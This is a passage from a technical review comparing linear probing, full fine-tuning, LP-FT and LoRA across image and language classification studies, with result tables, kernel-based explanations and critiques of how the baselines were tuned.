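Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, repeated three of the 2022 experiments. They trained on CIFAR-10, on DomainNet's sketches and on Living-17, starting from MoCo-v2 for CIFAR-10 and Living-17 and from a CLIP ResNet-50 for DomainNet. Every result is an average over three seeds. They also added four kinds of test, because a classifier can keep its accuracy and still be unsafe to use:

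- Corrupted images: accuracy on familiar images after adding noise, blur and similar damage.
- Adversarial attack: accuracy after an attacker has changed each pixel by less than 1% of its range, choosing the changes to cause mistakes.
- Calibration: whether a network that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time. The error is $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_c[(P(\text{correct}\mid c)-c)^2]}$, where $c$ is the confidence.
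- Anomaly detection: whether the network can tell images that belong to none of its categories, such as random noise or textures, from ones that do. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Training data | Method | Familiar (%) | Unfamiliar (%) | Corrupted (%) | Attacked (%) | Anomaly detection | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | LP | 95.2 | 81.2 | 70.1 | 23.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
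| Living-17 | FT | 95.2 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 15.6 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Living-17 | LP-FT | 96.4 | 82.6 | 74.3 | 21.4 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DomainNet | LP | 89.1 | 80.1 | 60.2 | 17.7 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| DomainNet | FT | 76.1 | 45.2 | 51.9 | 41.6 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| DomainNet | LP-FT | 89.9 | 79.9 | 63.4 | 19.3 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | LP | 91.4 | 81.9 and 81.9 | 69.1 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | FT | 95.4 | 89.6 and 85.5 | 74.3 | 2.3 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
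| CIFAR-10 | LP-FT | 94.4 | 87.8 and 85.8 | 69.2 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

CIFAR-10 has two figures for unfamiliar images, one for STL and one for CIFAR-10.1. The last column, CKA, measures how similar the features are before and after fine-tuning.

On Living-17, LP-FT was 10.9 points more accurate than full fine-tuning on unfamiliar animals. On DomainNet, LP-FT nearly tied with the linear probe, and both were about 35 points ahead of full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning was 1.9 points more accurate than LP-FT on one of the two unfamiliar sets and 0.4 points less accurate on the other. Full fine-tuning also did better than LP-FT on corrupted and adversarially attacked images.

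Trivedi and colleagues ranked the three methods on each measure and averaged the ranks over the datasets. LP-FT ranked best overall, but full fine-tuning ranked first under attack and for calibration on unfamiliar images, and linear probing ranked first for calibration on familiar ones. The researchers conclude that limiting distortion isn't enough to make a fine-tuned model safe.

Some of these measurements need caution. Full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 had a perfect average anomaly score across seven very different sets of odd images, while the other two methods did little better than guessing. On DomainNet, the fully fine-tuned network was by far the least accurate on ordinary images and by far the most accurate under attack, but on Living-17 it was the least accurate under attack. The paper also gives two different sets of calibration scores for the DomainNet probe.

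The accuracy figures are easier to compare with the 2022 ones. LP-FT got 82.6% on Living-17's unfamiliar animals in both studies, but its lead over full fine-tuning grew from 4.8 points to 10.9 because full fine-tuning did 6 points worse in the re-run. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning averaged about 87.5% over the two unfamiliar sets in both studies, while LP-FT dropped from 92.1% to 86.8%. The linear probe's scores on Living-17 and DomainNet changed by no more than 1.3 points between the studies. A probe has few settings to tune, whereas the other two methods depend heavily on tuning.

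### How little LP-FT changes the features

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores how similar two sets of features are. Put the features of many images before fine-tuning in a table $Z$, one row per image, and the features of the same images afterwards in a table $Z'$. Subtract the mean from each column. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(Z,Z') = \frac{\|Z^\top Z'\|_F^2}{\|Z^\top Z\|_F\,\|Z'^\top Z'\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. Rotating all the features together, or scaling them all by the same factor, leaves it at 1. So CKA ignores changes that a new head could easily undo, which the straight-line distances of the 2022 paper did not. Suppose a network has two features that vary equally and independently. Doubling both gives a CKA of 1, and doubling only one gives $5/(\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt{17}) = 0.86$.

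LP-FT scored 0.99 on Living-17 and 0.92 on DomainNet, against 0.78 and 0.61 for full fine-tuning. Its fine-tuning stage therefore hardly changed the features on these two datasets. That stage still raised accuracy on corrupted Living-17 images by 4 points over the probe, so small feature changes can affect accuracy.

The scores were high partly because of the settings. Trivedi and colleagues found that LP-FT worked acceptably only with tiny learning rates and frozen batch normalisation. On DomainNet they used a learning rate of 0.0000003 for LP-FT's second stage and 0.0003 for full fine-tuning, a thousand times higher, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 35-point gap comes from the trained head and how much from the learning rate. A fairer control would train the random head at a normal rate and the layers below it at 0.0000003, which is close to two-timescale training. On CIFAR-10,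 full fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.00001, thirty times lower than on DomainNet, and matched LP-FT.

CKA also can't show whether the features changed unevenly, as they would under the distortion hypothesis. The scores in the table compare only the features of familiar images.

### A rival explanation: simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to rely on the easiest cue that predicts the answer and ignore harder, more reliable ones, as the networks that classified the Waterbirds images by their backgrounds did. Feature distortion can occur even when the data contain no such cue.

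Trivedi and colleagues tested for it with pairs of pictures joined like the two halves of a domino. One half is a CIFAR-10 photograph, which determines the right answer, and the other is a handwritten digit. Each category has its own digit, such as 2 for birds, and the digit matched the photograph in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. Digits are much easier to recognise than birds, so a network can do very well without learning much about the photographs.

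They tested the networks on dominoes with photographs from STL instead of CIFAR-10. In one version the digits still matched the photographs. In the other the digits were random, so a network that used only the digit would get about 10% accuracy.

| Digit matches in training | Method | Unfamiliar photo, matching digit (%) | Unfamiliar photo, random digit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | LP | 91.6 | 79.1 |
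| 95% | FT | 98.1 | 60.2 |
| 95% | LP-FT | 97.9 | 84.2 |
| 95% | Trained from scratch | 91.2 | 18.2 |
| 99% | LP | 93.9 | 78.6 |
| 99% | FT | 99.3 | 36.3 |
| 99% | LP-FT | 94.8 | 78.1 |
| 99% | Trained from scratch | 96.0 | 12.0 |
| 100% | LP | 95.1 | 77.0 |
| 100% | FT | 97.9 | 27.0 |
| 100% | LP-FT | 95.9 | 75.5 |
| 100% | Trained from scratch | 94.4 | 10.6 |

Fully fine-tuned networks relied on the digit, and did so more as the match became more reliable. The linear probe's accuracy on random digits stayed between 77% and 79%. LP-FT was the most accurate method when 5% of the training digits were wrong, but slightly less accurate than the probe when the digits were nearly always right. With so few counterexamples, the fine-tuning stage apparently moved the network towards relying on the digit.

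This experiment shows that full fine-tuning is prone to simplicity bias when the training data contain a strong shortcut. It doesn't show that shortcuts caused the losses on Living-17 or DomainNet, where none were deliberately added. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that shortcuts caused the loss on DomainNet, because the fully fine-tuned network had high training accuracy but did badly on new sketches, though overfitting would produce the same pattern.

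They also tried to reduce the bias by changing how the head trains before fine-tuning begins. All three methods change only the head, so they cost little:

- Uncertainty-driven perturbation moves each image's features $h$ a small distance in the direction that makes the probe least certain, $\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} H(g(h+\delta))$, and trains on the moved features. Here $g$ is the probe and $H$ is the entropy of its predicted probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal.
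- Virtual adversarial training looks for the small movement that changes the prediction most, and penalises the probe for changing it.
- Averaging trains several sparse probes, which should rely on different features, and uses the mean of their weights.

On the dominoes with random digits, these versions of LP-FT were at least 2 points more accurate than ordinary LP-FT. Applying the first two during fine-tuning instead of head training worked less well, by up to 4 points. The gains on real images were smaller:

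| Accuracy on unfamiliar images (%) | LP-FT | Uncertainty-driven | Adversarial | Averaged probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 82.5 | 81.6 |
| DomainNet | 79.9 | 79.7 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (average of two sets) | 86.8 | 88.5 | 89.0 | 88.9 |

Only CIFAR-10 improved noticeably, by about 2 points. Adversarial training of the probe also raised accuracy on its corrupted images from 69.2% to 74.4%, as good as full fine-tuning. Every version had almost the same CKA as ordinary LP-FT, so less distortion can't explain the improvement. This is the paper's best evidence that a second factor matters, though it comes from a small gain on one dataset.

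### Was full fine-tuning run badly?

A fully fine-tuned network can represent anything a linear probe can. When full fine-tuning gets 76% on new sketches and the probe gets 89%, as in the DomainNet re-run, something went wrong in training. The 2022 run had a milder version of the same problem.

The optimiser may be part of the explanation. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2022) has the same lead author as the original distortion paper but studies a different cause of failure. It compares SGD with AdamW. SGD, ordinary gradient descent on small batches, uses the same learning rate for every weight, while AdamW shrinks the steps of weights whose gradients are consistently large.

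They fine-tuned seven pretrained networks on five datasets, always from a random head. For every combination they tried six learning rates, and they chose the rate and stopping point on familiar images. The table gives average accuracy on the five unfamiliar test sets:

| Pretrained network | SGD (%) | AdamW (%) | SGD with first layer frozen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 66.8 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
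| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.9 | 76.0 | 75.9 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 68.2 | 70.7 | 71.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 77.3 | 79.5 | 79.4 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 75.8 | 75.6 | 77.0 |
| BiT ResNet-50 | 73.1 | 73.6 | 74.4 |
| BiT ResNet-101 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| Average | 72.0 | 76.0 | 76.7 |

The choice of optimiser matters much more for CLIP than for the other networks. Without the two CLIP networks, AdamW's average advantage over SGD is 1 point. The most extreme case is the larger CLIP network on DomainNet, which was trained on sketches and tested on photographs. Its accuracy on photographs was 60.8% with SGD and 93.8% with AdamW, while its accuracy on new sketches was 84.3% with SGD and 96.9% with AdamW. The smaller CLIP network's results varied widely with SGD, and the 90% confidence interval for its accuracy on photographs extended 18 points either side of the mean.

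Kumar, Shen and colleagues traced the problem to the first layer, which in a vision transformer turns patches of the image into lists of numbers. In the newer networks, this layer has far larger gradients than the layers above it, so SGD changes it too much. The layer holds under 1% of the weights, but freezing it raised SGD's accuracy to AdamW's level. Freezing it under AdamW made little difference (average accuracy was 76.5%), as one would expect if AdamW already keeps the layer from changing too much.

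They also pretrained one ResNet design with each optimiser. The version pretrained with AdamW had large first-layer gradients and did worse on unfamiliar data when they fine-tuned it with SGD, while the version pretrained with SGD had neither problem. They conclude that the main cause is probably a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers.

These results fit poorly with the idea that feature distortion explains the largest losses. All these networks started with a random head, which is supposed to cause the distortion, yet one still classified 93.8% of unfamiliar photographs correctly. The 33-point gain came from protecting the bottom layers of the network and didn't involve the head.

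The optimiser explains only part of the accuracy loss, though. The smaller CLIP network, a ViT-B/16, is the same model that the 2022 paper tested on Living-17, where its linear probe got 87.6% on unfamiliar animals. Full fine-tuning got 80.0% with SGD, 82.8% with AdamW and 83.2% with SGD and a frozen first layer. Better optimisation closed about two fifths of the gap to the probe. These numbers don't allow the same comparison on DomainNet, because the 2022 probe used a smaller CLIP network than this study did, and this study ran no probes.

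SGD usually did better than AdamW when networks pretrained on ImageNet were fine-tuned on Living-17, whose images come from ImageNet. ConvNeXt got 94.0% with SGD and 90.3% with AdamW. Kumar, Shen and colleagues suggest that SGD works well when the new data are close to the pretraining data. They also report that combining a frozen first layer with training the head first can bring further gains, so the two remedies seem to address at least partly separate problems.

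More recent work on CLIP also suggests that a random head isn't the only cause of the accuracy loss. *One Last Attention for Your Vision-Language Model* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet and tests it on five shifted sets. It introduces RAda, which trains a small add-on at the end of the network. Like a linear probe, RAda was less accurate than full fine-tuning on familiar images but more accurate on most of the shifted sets, though not on ImageNetV2. Full fine-tuning that started from a trained RAda add-on beat ordinary full fine-tuning on all five sets and also beat LP-FT. The classifier in these experiments started from CLIP's encoding of the category names, so full fine-tuning lost accuracy even without a random head.

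### Models that many clients share

In the federated experiments by Chen and colleagues, LP-FT's lead varied with the dataset. They trained a shared network for 100 rounds, then let each client fine-tune it for 15 epochs. The clients' data differed in several ways. In two datasets, each of 50 clients had a different kind of image damage. In Digit5, the digits came from five sources, and in DomainNet, the six clients had different visual styles. In CheXpert (chest X-rays) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities), each client's data had a misleading link between the answer and a person's sex.

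| Dataset | Other clients' data: FT (%) | Other clients' data: LP-FT (%) | Own data: FT (%) | Own data: LP-FT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, damaged | 44.2 | 55.4 | 54.5 | 63.6 |
| CIFAR-100, damaged | 14.5 | 25.4 | 20.1 | 32.6 |
| Digit5 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| DomainNet | 42.5 | 57.5 | 64.9 | 68.5 |
| CheXpert | 76.3 | 77.5 | 76.2 | 77.6 |
| CelebA | 73.8 | 83.3 | 90.6 | 93.2 |

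LP-FT leads by 10 to 15 points on other clients' data, except on the X-rays, where full fine-tuning had lost little. It isn't always the best on a client's own data. Penalizing movement away from the shared weights did better on Digit5 (92.1%) and CelebA (93.7%), and updating only the most relevant weights did better on DomainNet (69.6%).

To test whether LP-FT is more accurate only because it fits the local data less closely, Chen and colleagues held the training loss of both methods at the same level. Whenever the loss fell below a set floor, they reversed the gradient to raise it. LP-FT was still more accurate on other clients' data at all three floors they tested.

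They also gave the clients conflicting labels by swapping different pairs of classes for different clients in 20% to 50% of cases. At every swap rate, LP-FT was 14 to 18 points more accurate than full fine-tuning on other clients' data, but up to 2 points less accurate on the client's own data. The clear failure is still the case where clients have very different mixes of categories.

The paper compares LP-FT with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small add-on matrices, and with adapters, which are small extra layers. On other clients' DomainNet data, LP-FT got 57.5%, LoRA about 27% and adapters about 40%. This is not a fair test. The LoRA and adapter results come from a vision transformer, but the LP-FT figures are identical to the ones for a ResNet-50, so the networks probably differ.

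The default optimiser was Adam, a close relative of AdamW, with a learning rate of 0.001, which is high for fine-tuning. Hwang and colleagues used a rate a hundred times lower when they found much smaller accuracy losses on CLIP. Chen and colleagues also tried lower rates for full fine-tuning, and accuracy on other clients' data still fell as local training went on. So the direction of the result looks sound, though the margins in the table may be larger than someone who tuned the learning rate carefully would see.

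### Very few labels

In the linear theory, a training set too small to cover the familiar data causes the same harm as a shift. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *FACT*, tested a similar case without separate unfamiliar data. They studied active fine-tuning, in which an algorithm chooses a small set of images for people to label and the network trains only on those. Their main network was a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet photographs without labels. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images.

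| Dataset | Share labelled | FT (%) | LP (%) | LP-FT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 54.4 | 76.3 | 76.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 90.1 | 90.5 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 26.1 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 71.0 | 71.6 | 78.4 |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 36.8 | 53.0 | 53.7 |
| ImageNet | 2% | 54.2 | 63.7 | 64.2 |
| Aircraft models | 5% | 14.4 | 9.4 | 14.7 |
| Aircraft models | 30% | 47.3 | 33.2 | 47.9 |
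| Car models | 5% | 6.8 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Car models | 30% | 51.9 | 23.6 | 48.9 |

With 50 labelled images (0.1% of CIFAR-10), LP-FT was 22 points more accurate than full fine-tuning. It was no better than the probe alone, presumably because a probe can fit 50 images almost perfectly, leaving almost no error for the second stage to correct. With a thousand images, its lead over full fine-tuning fell to 3 points.

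Results differ for cars and aircraft. Telling a 2012 model from its predecessor depends on details that general-purpose features barely capture. On cars with 30% of the labels, the probe got less than half of full fine-tuning's accuracy, and LP-FT was 3 points less accurate than full fine-tuning. With 20% of the labels, LP-FT was 2.5 points less accurate.

Xu and colleagues then added a third stage, training a new lightweight classifier on the fine-tuned features with the same labelled images. It raised accuracy by another 10 points on CIFAR-10 with 50 labels and by 23 points on CIFAR-100 with 500. This suggests that much of the remaining loss came from how the head used the features rather than from the features themselves. But the new classifier can combine information from different parts of the image, so it isn't equivalent to a linear head.

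The full fine-tuning baseline is again questionable because it ran for 300 passes through the data, compared with 50 for the other methods, and started from a common default learning rate.

*Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) found LP-FT generally ineffective for fine-tuning large vision transformers when data is scarce. Updating the whole network on few examples often lowered accuracy noticeably, even after training the head first, and restricting the second stage to the normalisation layers didn't fix this. The more favourable results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet don't really contradict this finding, since those images are much like the photographs the network was pretrained on, whereas the 2025 paper includes harder targets, such as microscope images of tissue.

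### A medical case where the probe fails

*Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* compared ways of adapting a model to judge whether a lung nodule is malignant, using 6,163 three-dimensional scan patches and some clinical information. A linear probe scored 59.5%, little better than guessing. Full fine-tuning scored 90.0%, and Howard and Ruder's gradual unfreezing scored 87.5%. Training with smaller learning rates for lower layers scored 82.6% despite having the lowest training loss, which suggests overfitting.

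All four methods ran for 20 epochs. That may be too few for a probe, which Trivedi and colleagues trained for 200, but more training seems unlikely to have closed a 30-point gap. The experiment did not include LP-FT or a test on scans from another source. Gradual unfreezing, the closest method tested to LP-FT, did slightly worse than full fine-tuning.

### What predicts the outcome

These studies differ in how well the pretrained features suit the task, how large the shift is, and how carefully the researchers tuned full fine-tuning. The probe's lead over full fine-tuning on familiar data is a rough measure of feature quality. The last column below uses unfamiliar data where a study includes it and ordinary test data otherwise.

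| Case | Probe's lead on familiar data (points) | Shift | Full fine-tuning baseline | LP-FT's lead over FT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet re-run | +13.0 | Large | Badly fitted | +34.7 |
| Living-17 re-run | 0 | Moderate | Weaker than in 2022 | +10.9 |
| CIFAR-10 re-run | −4.0 | Small to moderate | Sound | −0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 labels | +21.9 | None | Little tuning | +21.9 |
| Car models, 30% of labels | −28.3 | None | Little tuning | −3.0 |
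| Lung nodules | −30.5 | None | Little tuning | −2.5 (gradual unfreezing) |

Feature quality best predicts which method performs best. The size of the shift is a weaker predictor, since LP-FT gained 22 points in one case with no shift and lost 3 in another. Within a single dataset, a larger shift tends to favour linear probing, as in the original ImageNet results, but only when the features are already good.

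How well the baseline is tuned mostly affects the size of the gap. For CLIP, tuning can matter more than anything else, since changing the optimiser alone changed the accuracy of full fine-tuning by 33 points on DomainNet. Poor tuning also distorts the measure of feature quality, because a probe looks better next to a badly trained network. This accounts for part of the 13-point lead on DomainNet.

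Someone with labelled images only from North America can still make this check by tuning full fine-tuning properly, including the optimiser, and seeing whether a probe comes close to it on held-out North American images. The check isn't reliable enough to use alone. With 1% of CIFAR-100's labels, the probe was 2 points worse than full fine-tuning and LP-FT was 11 points better than it. In the 2022 satellite experiment, the probe was 7.4 points behind full fine-tuning on North American images, yet LP-FT was 4.8 points ahead of it in Africa and Europe.

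## Does the account carry over to language models?

The image classifiers in the earlier experiments mostly got a new head. Language models get one only for some uses. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its output layer has one row of weights for every token it knows, and pretraining trains that layer along with all the others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a long technical guide, sets out which uses keep that layer and which add a new one:

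| Use | Output | Output layer when tuning starts |
|---|---|---|
| Training on example text, such as instructions and good answers | The next token | Pretrained |
| Reward model, which scores how good an answer is | One number | New |
| Value model, which predicts the coming reward during reinforcement learning | One number | New |

A text classifier, such as one that sorts reviews into positive and negative, usually gets a new head too.

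The 2022 argument assumes that the head starts far from the ideal one. This is true of reward models, value models and most text classifiers, but not of a model tuned to write text, because its output layer already turns its features into sensible words. Linear probing also has no clean equivalent for models that write text. Most modern language models use the same weights to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens, so training only the output layer would also change how the model represents its input.

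Either approach works for a multiple-choice task. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen3 models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, once with a new scoring head and once by having the model write the label of its answer. The new head was 2.5 points more accurate for the smallest model (81.0% against 78.5%) and 1.5 points more accurate for the next. For the largest, with 4 billion weights, the difference was 0.3 points and not statistically significant. So the new head did no harm on familiar questions, which is what the distortion hypothesis would predict, but the hypothesis is about accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

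### How the size of the head affects the features

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) extends the 2022 explanation to text classifiers using the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the first-order approximation that Ren and colleagues also used. When the weights change slightly, a network's output changes by roughly its derivative with respect to each weight times the change in that weight, summed over all weights. Gradient descent picks the changes using the same derivatives on the training examples. Multiplying the two sets of derivatives and summing over the weights gives the kernel $\Theta(x, x_i)$, which measures how much a training step on example $x_i$ changes the output for another text $x$.

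Write the network as $f(x) = V h(x) + b$, where $h(x)$ is the list of features, $V$ the head's weights (one row per category) and $b$ one constant per category. The kernel then splits into two parts:

$$\Theta(x,x_i) = P(x,x_i) + F(x,x_i),$$

$$P = \bigl(h_0(x)^\top h_0(x_i) + 1\bigr) I, \qquad F = V_0\,K(x,x_i)\,V_0^\top.$$

The subscript 0 marks values at the start of fine-tuning, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $K$ is the kernel of the feature extractor on its own. $P$ comes from training the head. It depends only on how similar the pretrained features of the two texts are, so probing leaves it unchanged. $F$ comes from training the layers below and contains the head twice, because the errors pass down through the head to the features and the changed features pass back up through it to the output.

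One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the outputs and the features by

$$f_1(x) - f_0(x) = \eta\sum_i (P + F)\,\delta_i, \qquad h_1(x) - h_0(x) = \eta\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,V_0^\top \delta_i,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the correct answer for example $i$ minus the predicted probabilities. The second formula is the one that Ren and colleagues used, written for a linear head. In a two-layer linear network, $K(x, x_i)$ is the product $x^\top x_i$ times the identity matrix. It is zero when $x$ is at right angles to $x_i$, so the features of such an input don't move, which is the unchanged-features result of the 2022 proof. Nothing makes $K$ zero for unfamiliar text in a transformer, so the result doesn't carry over exactly.

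The formulas add the role of the head's size to the 2022 account. The head appears once in the change to the features and twice in $F$, so if the head is ten times larger, a step moves the features ten times as far but changes the outputs through them a hundred times as much. To raise a score by 3 through the features alone, the features must move 3 units along a head of length 1, but only 0.1 units along a head of length 30. With a large head, training can therefore fit the data while the features hardly move.

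The formulas alone don't show that a larger head reduces the total movement of the features, since they also imply that it moves the features further in any one step. The total movement is smaller only if training stops changing the weights once the outputs fit, or if the learning rate is lower, though in practice both tend to happen. Tomihari and Sato also trained with Adam, whose step sizes barely depend on gradient size, so a larger head didn't necessarily cause larger steps.

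Probing enlarges the head because doing so can lower the loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right category. With two categories and a score gap of 1 in favour of the right one, that probability is 0.73. Multiplying the head's weights by five raises the gap to 5 and the probability to 0.993, so the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.007 without changing which category scores highest. Probing can reduce the loss only by changing the head, whereas full fine-tuning can also change the features.

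### RoBERTa on 13 datasets

Tomihari and Sato tested this on RoBERTa-base, a widely used text model from 2019, with 13 classification datasets. They trained for ten passes through the data and kept the version with the best validation score. The table covers the eight datasets from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language tasks. The head's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, was a little under 1 before training.

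| Dataset | Head norm after probing | Feature movement, FT | Feature movement, LP-FT | LP (%) | FT (%) | LP-FT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 12.7 | 22.3 | 2.3 | 64.7 | 78.7 | 79.0 |
| CB (does one text imply another?) | 33.5 | 21.1 | 11.5 | 77.9 | 81.4 | 84.6 |
| RTE (the same question) | 28.6 | 21.2 | 3.3 | 57.7 | 74.7 | 76.8 |
| WiC (word meanings) | 32.1 | 20.8 | 2.3 | 61.3 | 65.9 | 66.1 |
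| CoLA (grammar; a correlation × 100) | 34.6 | 19.1 | 3.1 | 46.3 | 58.8 | 58.0 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 132 | 23.1 | 7.0 | 86.3 | 92.4 | 94.5 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 11.2 | 21.1 | 1.8 | 73.1 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 0.0002 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 63.5 |

Probing increased the head's norm at least elevenfold on every dataset except WSC, where the probe learned essentially nothing and all the methods probably picked the more common answer. In another set of runs, the norms after probing were 24.8 on CB and 31.0 on RTE. Full fine-tuning barely changed the norm (0.95 before and after on CB).

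I find that last result the most interesting in the paper. In the linear theory, the head and the features grow together, but in RoBERTa the random head seems to barely change while the features adapt to it. Tomihari and Sato's plots for CB show the same thing. After full fine-tuning, the head's rows have hardly moved and the features are clearly separated by category. This is probably because a head for two categories has about 1,500 weights, the layers below it have over a hundred million, and Adam moves each weight by a similar amount per step.

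LP-FT moved the features less on all eight datasets, and 6 to 12 times less on five of them. A lower learning rate can't explain all of the difference, though it was a serious problem for the DomainNet comparison by Trivedi and colleagues. On BoolQ, RTE and MRPC, both methods used a rate of 0.00001, but the features still moved 6 to 11 times less under LP-FT.

However, the size of the head doesn't explain the differences between datasets. MRPC had the smallest head of the seven successful probes and also the least feature movement, while SST-2 had the largest head and the second most movement. Because the datasets differ in size and other respects, Tomihari and Sato ran a better test, multiplying the head's weights by factors from 0.1 to 100 before fine-tuning. Under both LP-FT and full fine-tuning, the features almost always moved less when the head was larger. With large heads, LP-FT still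 generally moved the features less than full fine-tuning did, except on CB, which has only 225 training examples. So pointing the head in the right direction seems to matter, as well as its size.

Less feature movement isn't necessarily better, though. That experiment measured movement, not accuracy, and in the diagonal networks studied by Anguita and colleagues, a large new head made fine-tuning behave as if the network had never been pretrained.

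The accuracy results are much less striking than the feature measurements. LP-FT beat full fine-tuning on five datasets, lost on two and tied on WSC. Only its 2.1-point lead on SST-2 is clearly larger than the variation between random seeds. Linear probing was the least accurate method on every dataset except WSC, by as much as 17 points on RTE. On PubMed 20k, a task of sorting sentences from medical abstracts, full fine-tuning scored 87.1% and LP-FT 87.0%.

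### Unfamiliar reviews

Tomihari and Sato trained models on Amazon product reviews labelled with one of three sentiments, then tested them on unfamiliar data from three other sentiment datasets: DynaSent, SemEval (tweets) and SST-5 (film reviews).

| Method | Amazon (familiar) | DynaSent | SemEval | SST-5 | Average of the three unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 49.8 |
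| FT | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 | 56.4 |
| LP-FT | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 | 57.1 |
| LoRA | 86.1 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 72.9 | 58.3 |
| LP, then LoRA | 88.2 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 72.3 | 54.8 |

They conclude that LP-FT is more robust than full fine-tuning, but the evidence for that is thin. LP-FT led by 0.7 points on average, with gaps of 1.1, −0.2 and 1.3 points on the individual sets, and these differences are about the size of the variation between seeds. The features of the unfamiliar texts moved 8 to 11 times less under LP-FT. If feature movement were causing a large loss of accuracy here, preventing most of it should have helped more.

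LoRA did best on the unfamiliar sets. Training the head before LoRA raised accuracy on Amazon reviews by 2.1 points but lowered it by 3.5 points on the unfamiliar sets, the reverse of what the distortion account would predict.

In the same experiment, Tomihari and Sato also measured Fisher's discriminant ratio, which compares the distance between categories' average features with the spread inside each category. A higher ratio means the categories are easier to tell apart. On SST-5 it was 16.9 for the pretrained model, 22.6 after full fine-tuning and 20.2 after LP-FT. In the same order, the ratios were 1.24, 1.49 and 1.45 on SemEval and 1.94, 2.03 and 2.20 on DynaSent. Tomihari and Sato write that the ratio on unfamiliar data is higher for LP-FT than for full fine-tuning, but their figures support that only for DynaSent. By this measure, full fine-tuning improved the pretrained features on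 all three sets rather than damaging them.

None of this refutes the 2022 hypothesis, which requires good pretrained features. The probe's results show that RoBERTa's features weren't good enough for these tasks, at least for a linear head. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found the same in *GLUE-X* (2022), a benchmark of language tasks with test sets from other sources. With RoBERTa-base on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, linear probing was relatively inaccurate on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and LP-FT was only slightly better than full fine-tuning. They suggest that language tasks may be too complex for frozen features.

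Freezing showed the same weakness before 2022, depending on the model. Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019), in *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, compared freezing with fine-tuning on two early language models. With ELMo, freezing was better on all five tasks that involve comparing two sentences (for example, 79.6% against 76.4% on MNLI). With BERT, fine-tuning was as good or better on all five, and 6.7 points better on paraphrases. They suggest that the outcome depends on how closely the pretraining task resembles the new one, since BERT's pretraining included judging whether one sentence follows another in a text. These tests all used familiar data, and the frozen models had large trainable networks on top instead of linear heads, so this earlier comparison is related to the 2022 one but not the same.

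### Confidence and LoRA

A large head also makes the model more confident, because scaling up all the scores by the same factor raises confidence without changing the predicted category. Tomihari and Sato measured calibration error as the average gap between confidence and accuracy. LP-FT had a larger error than full fine-tuning on six of the eight GLUE and SuperGLUE datasets, most clearly on BoolQ (18.9% against 13.6%).

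The remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number chosen on validation data. This is the same as shrinking the head after training. It cut LP-FT's error on BoolQ to 2.4% and on RTE from 21.7% to 5.5%. It also reduced the error of full fine-tuning by similar amounts, but on WSC it slightly increased the error of both. These test sets are all familiar data, and the experiment didn't test whether the same temperature works on unfamiliar data. A temperature that suits Amazon reviews may not suit tweets.

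Tomihari and Sato also prove a result about LoRA in the two-layer linear network. LoRA adds a product of two narrow matrices to the pretrained weights, and the rank $r$ is their width. One of them starts with random entries of variance $\sigma^2$ and the other at zero. The head's part of the kernel is then identical to that of full fine-tuning, while the feature part is approximately $\sigma^2 r$ times as large:

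$$\bigl\|F^{\text{LoRA}} - \sigma^2 r F^{\text{FT}}\bigr\| \le c\,\epsilon\,\bigl\|V_0V_0^\top\bigr\|,$$

with probability at least $1 - 4e^{-(\epsilon^2-\epsilon^3)r/4}$, where $c$ bounds the size of the inputs. So in this approximation LoRA behaves like full fine-tuning with a different learning rate for the features, and the head matters to it in the same way.

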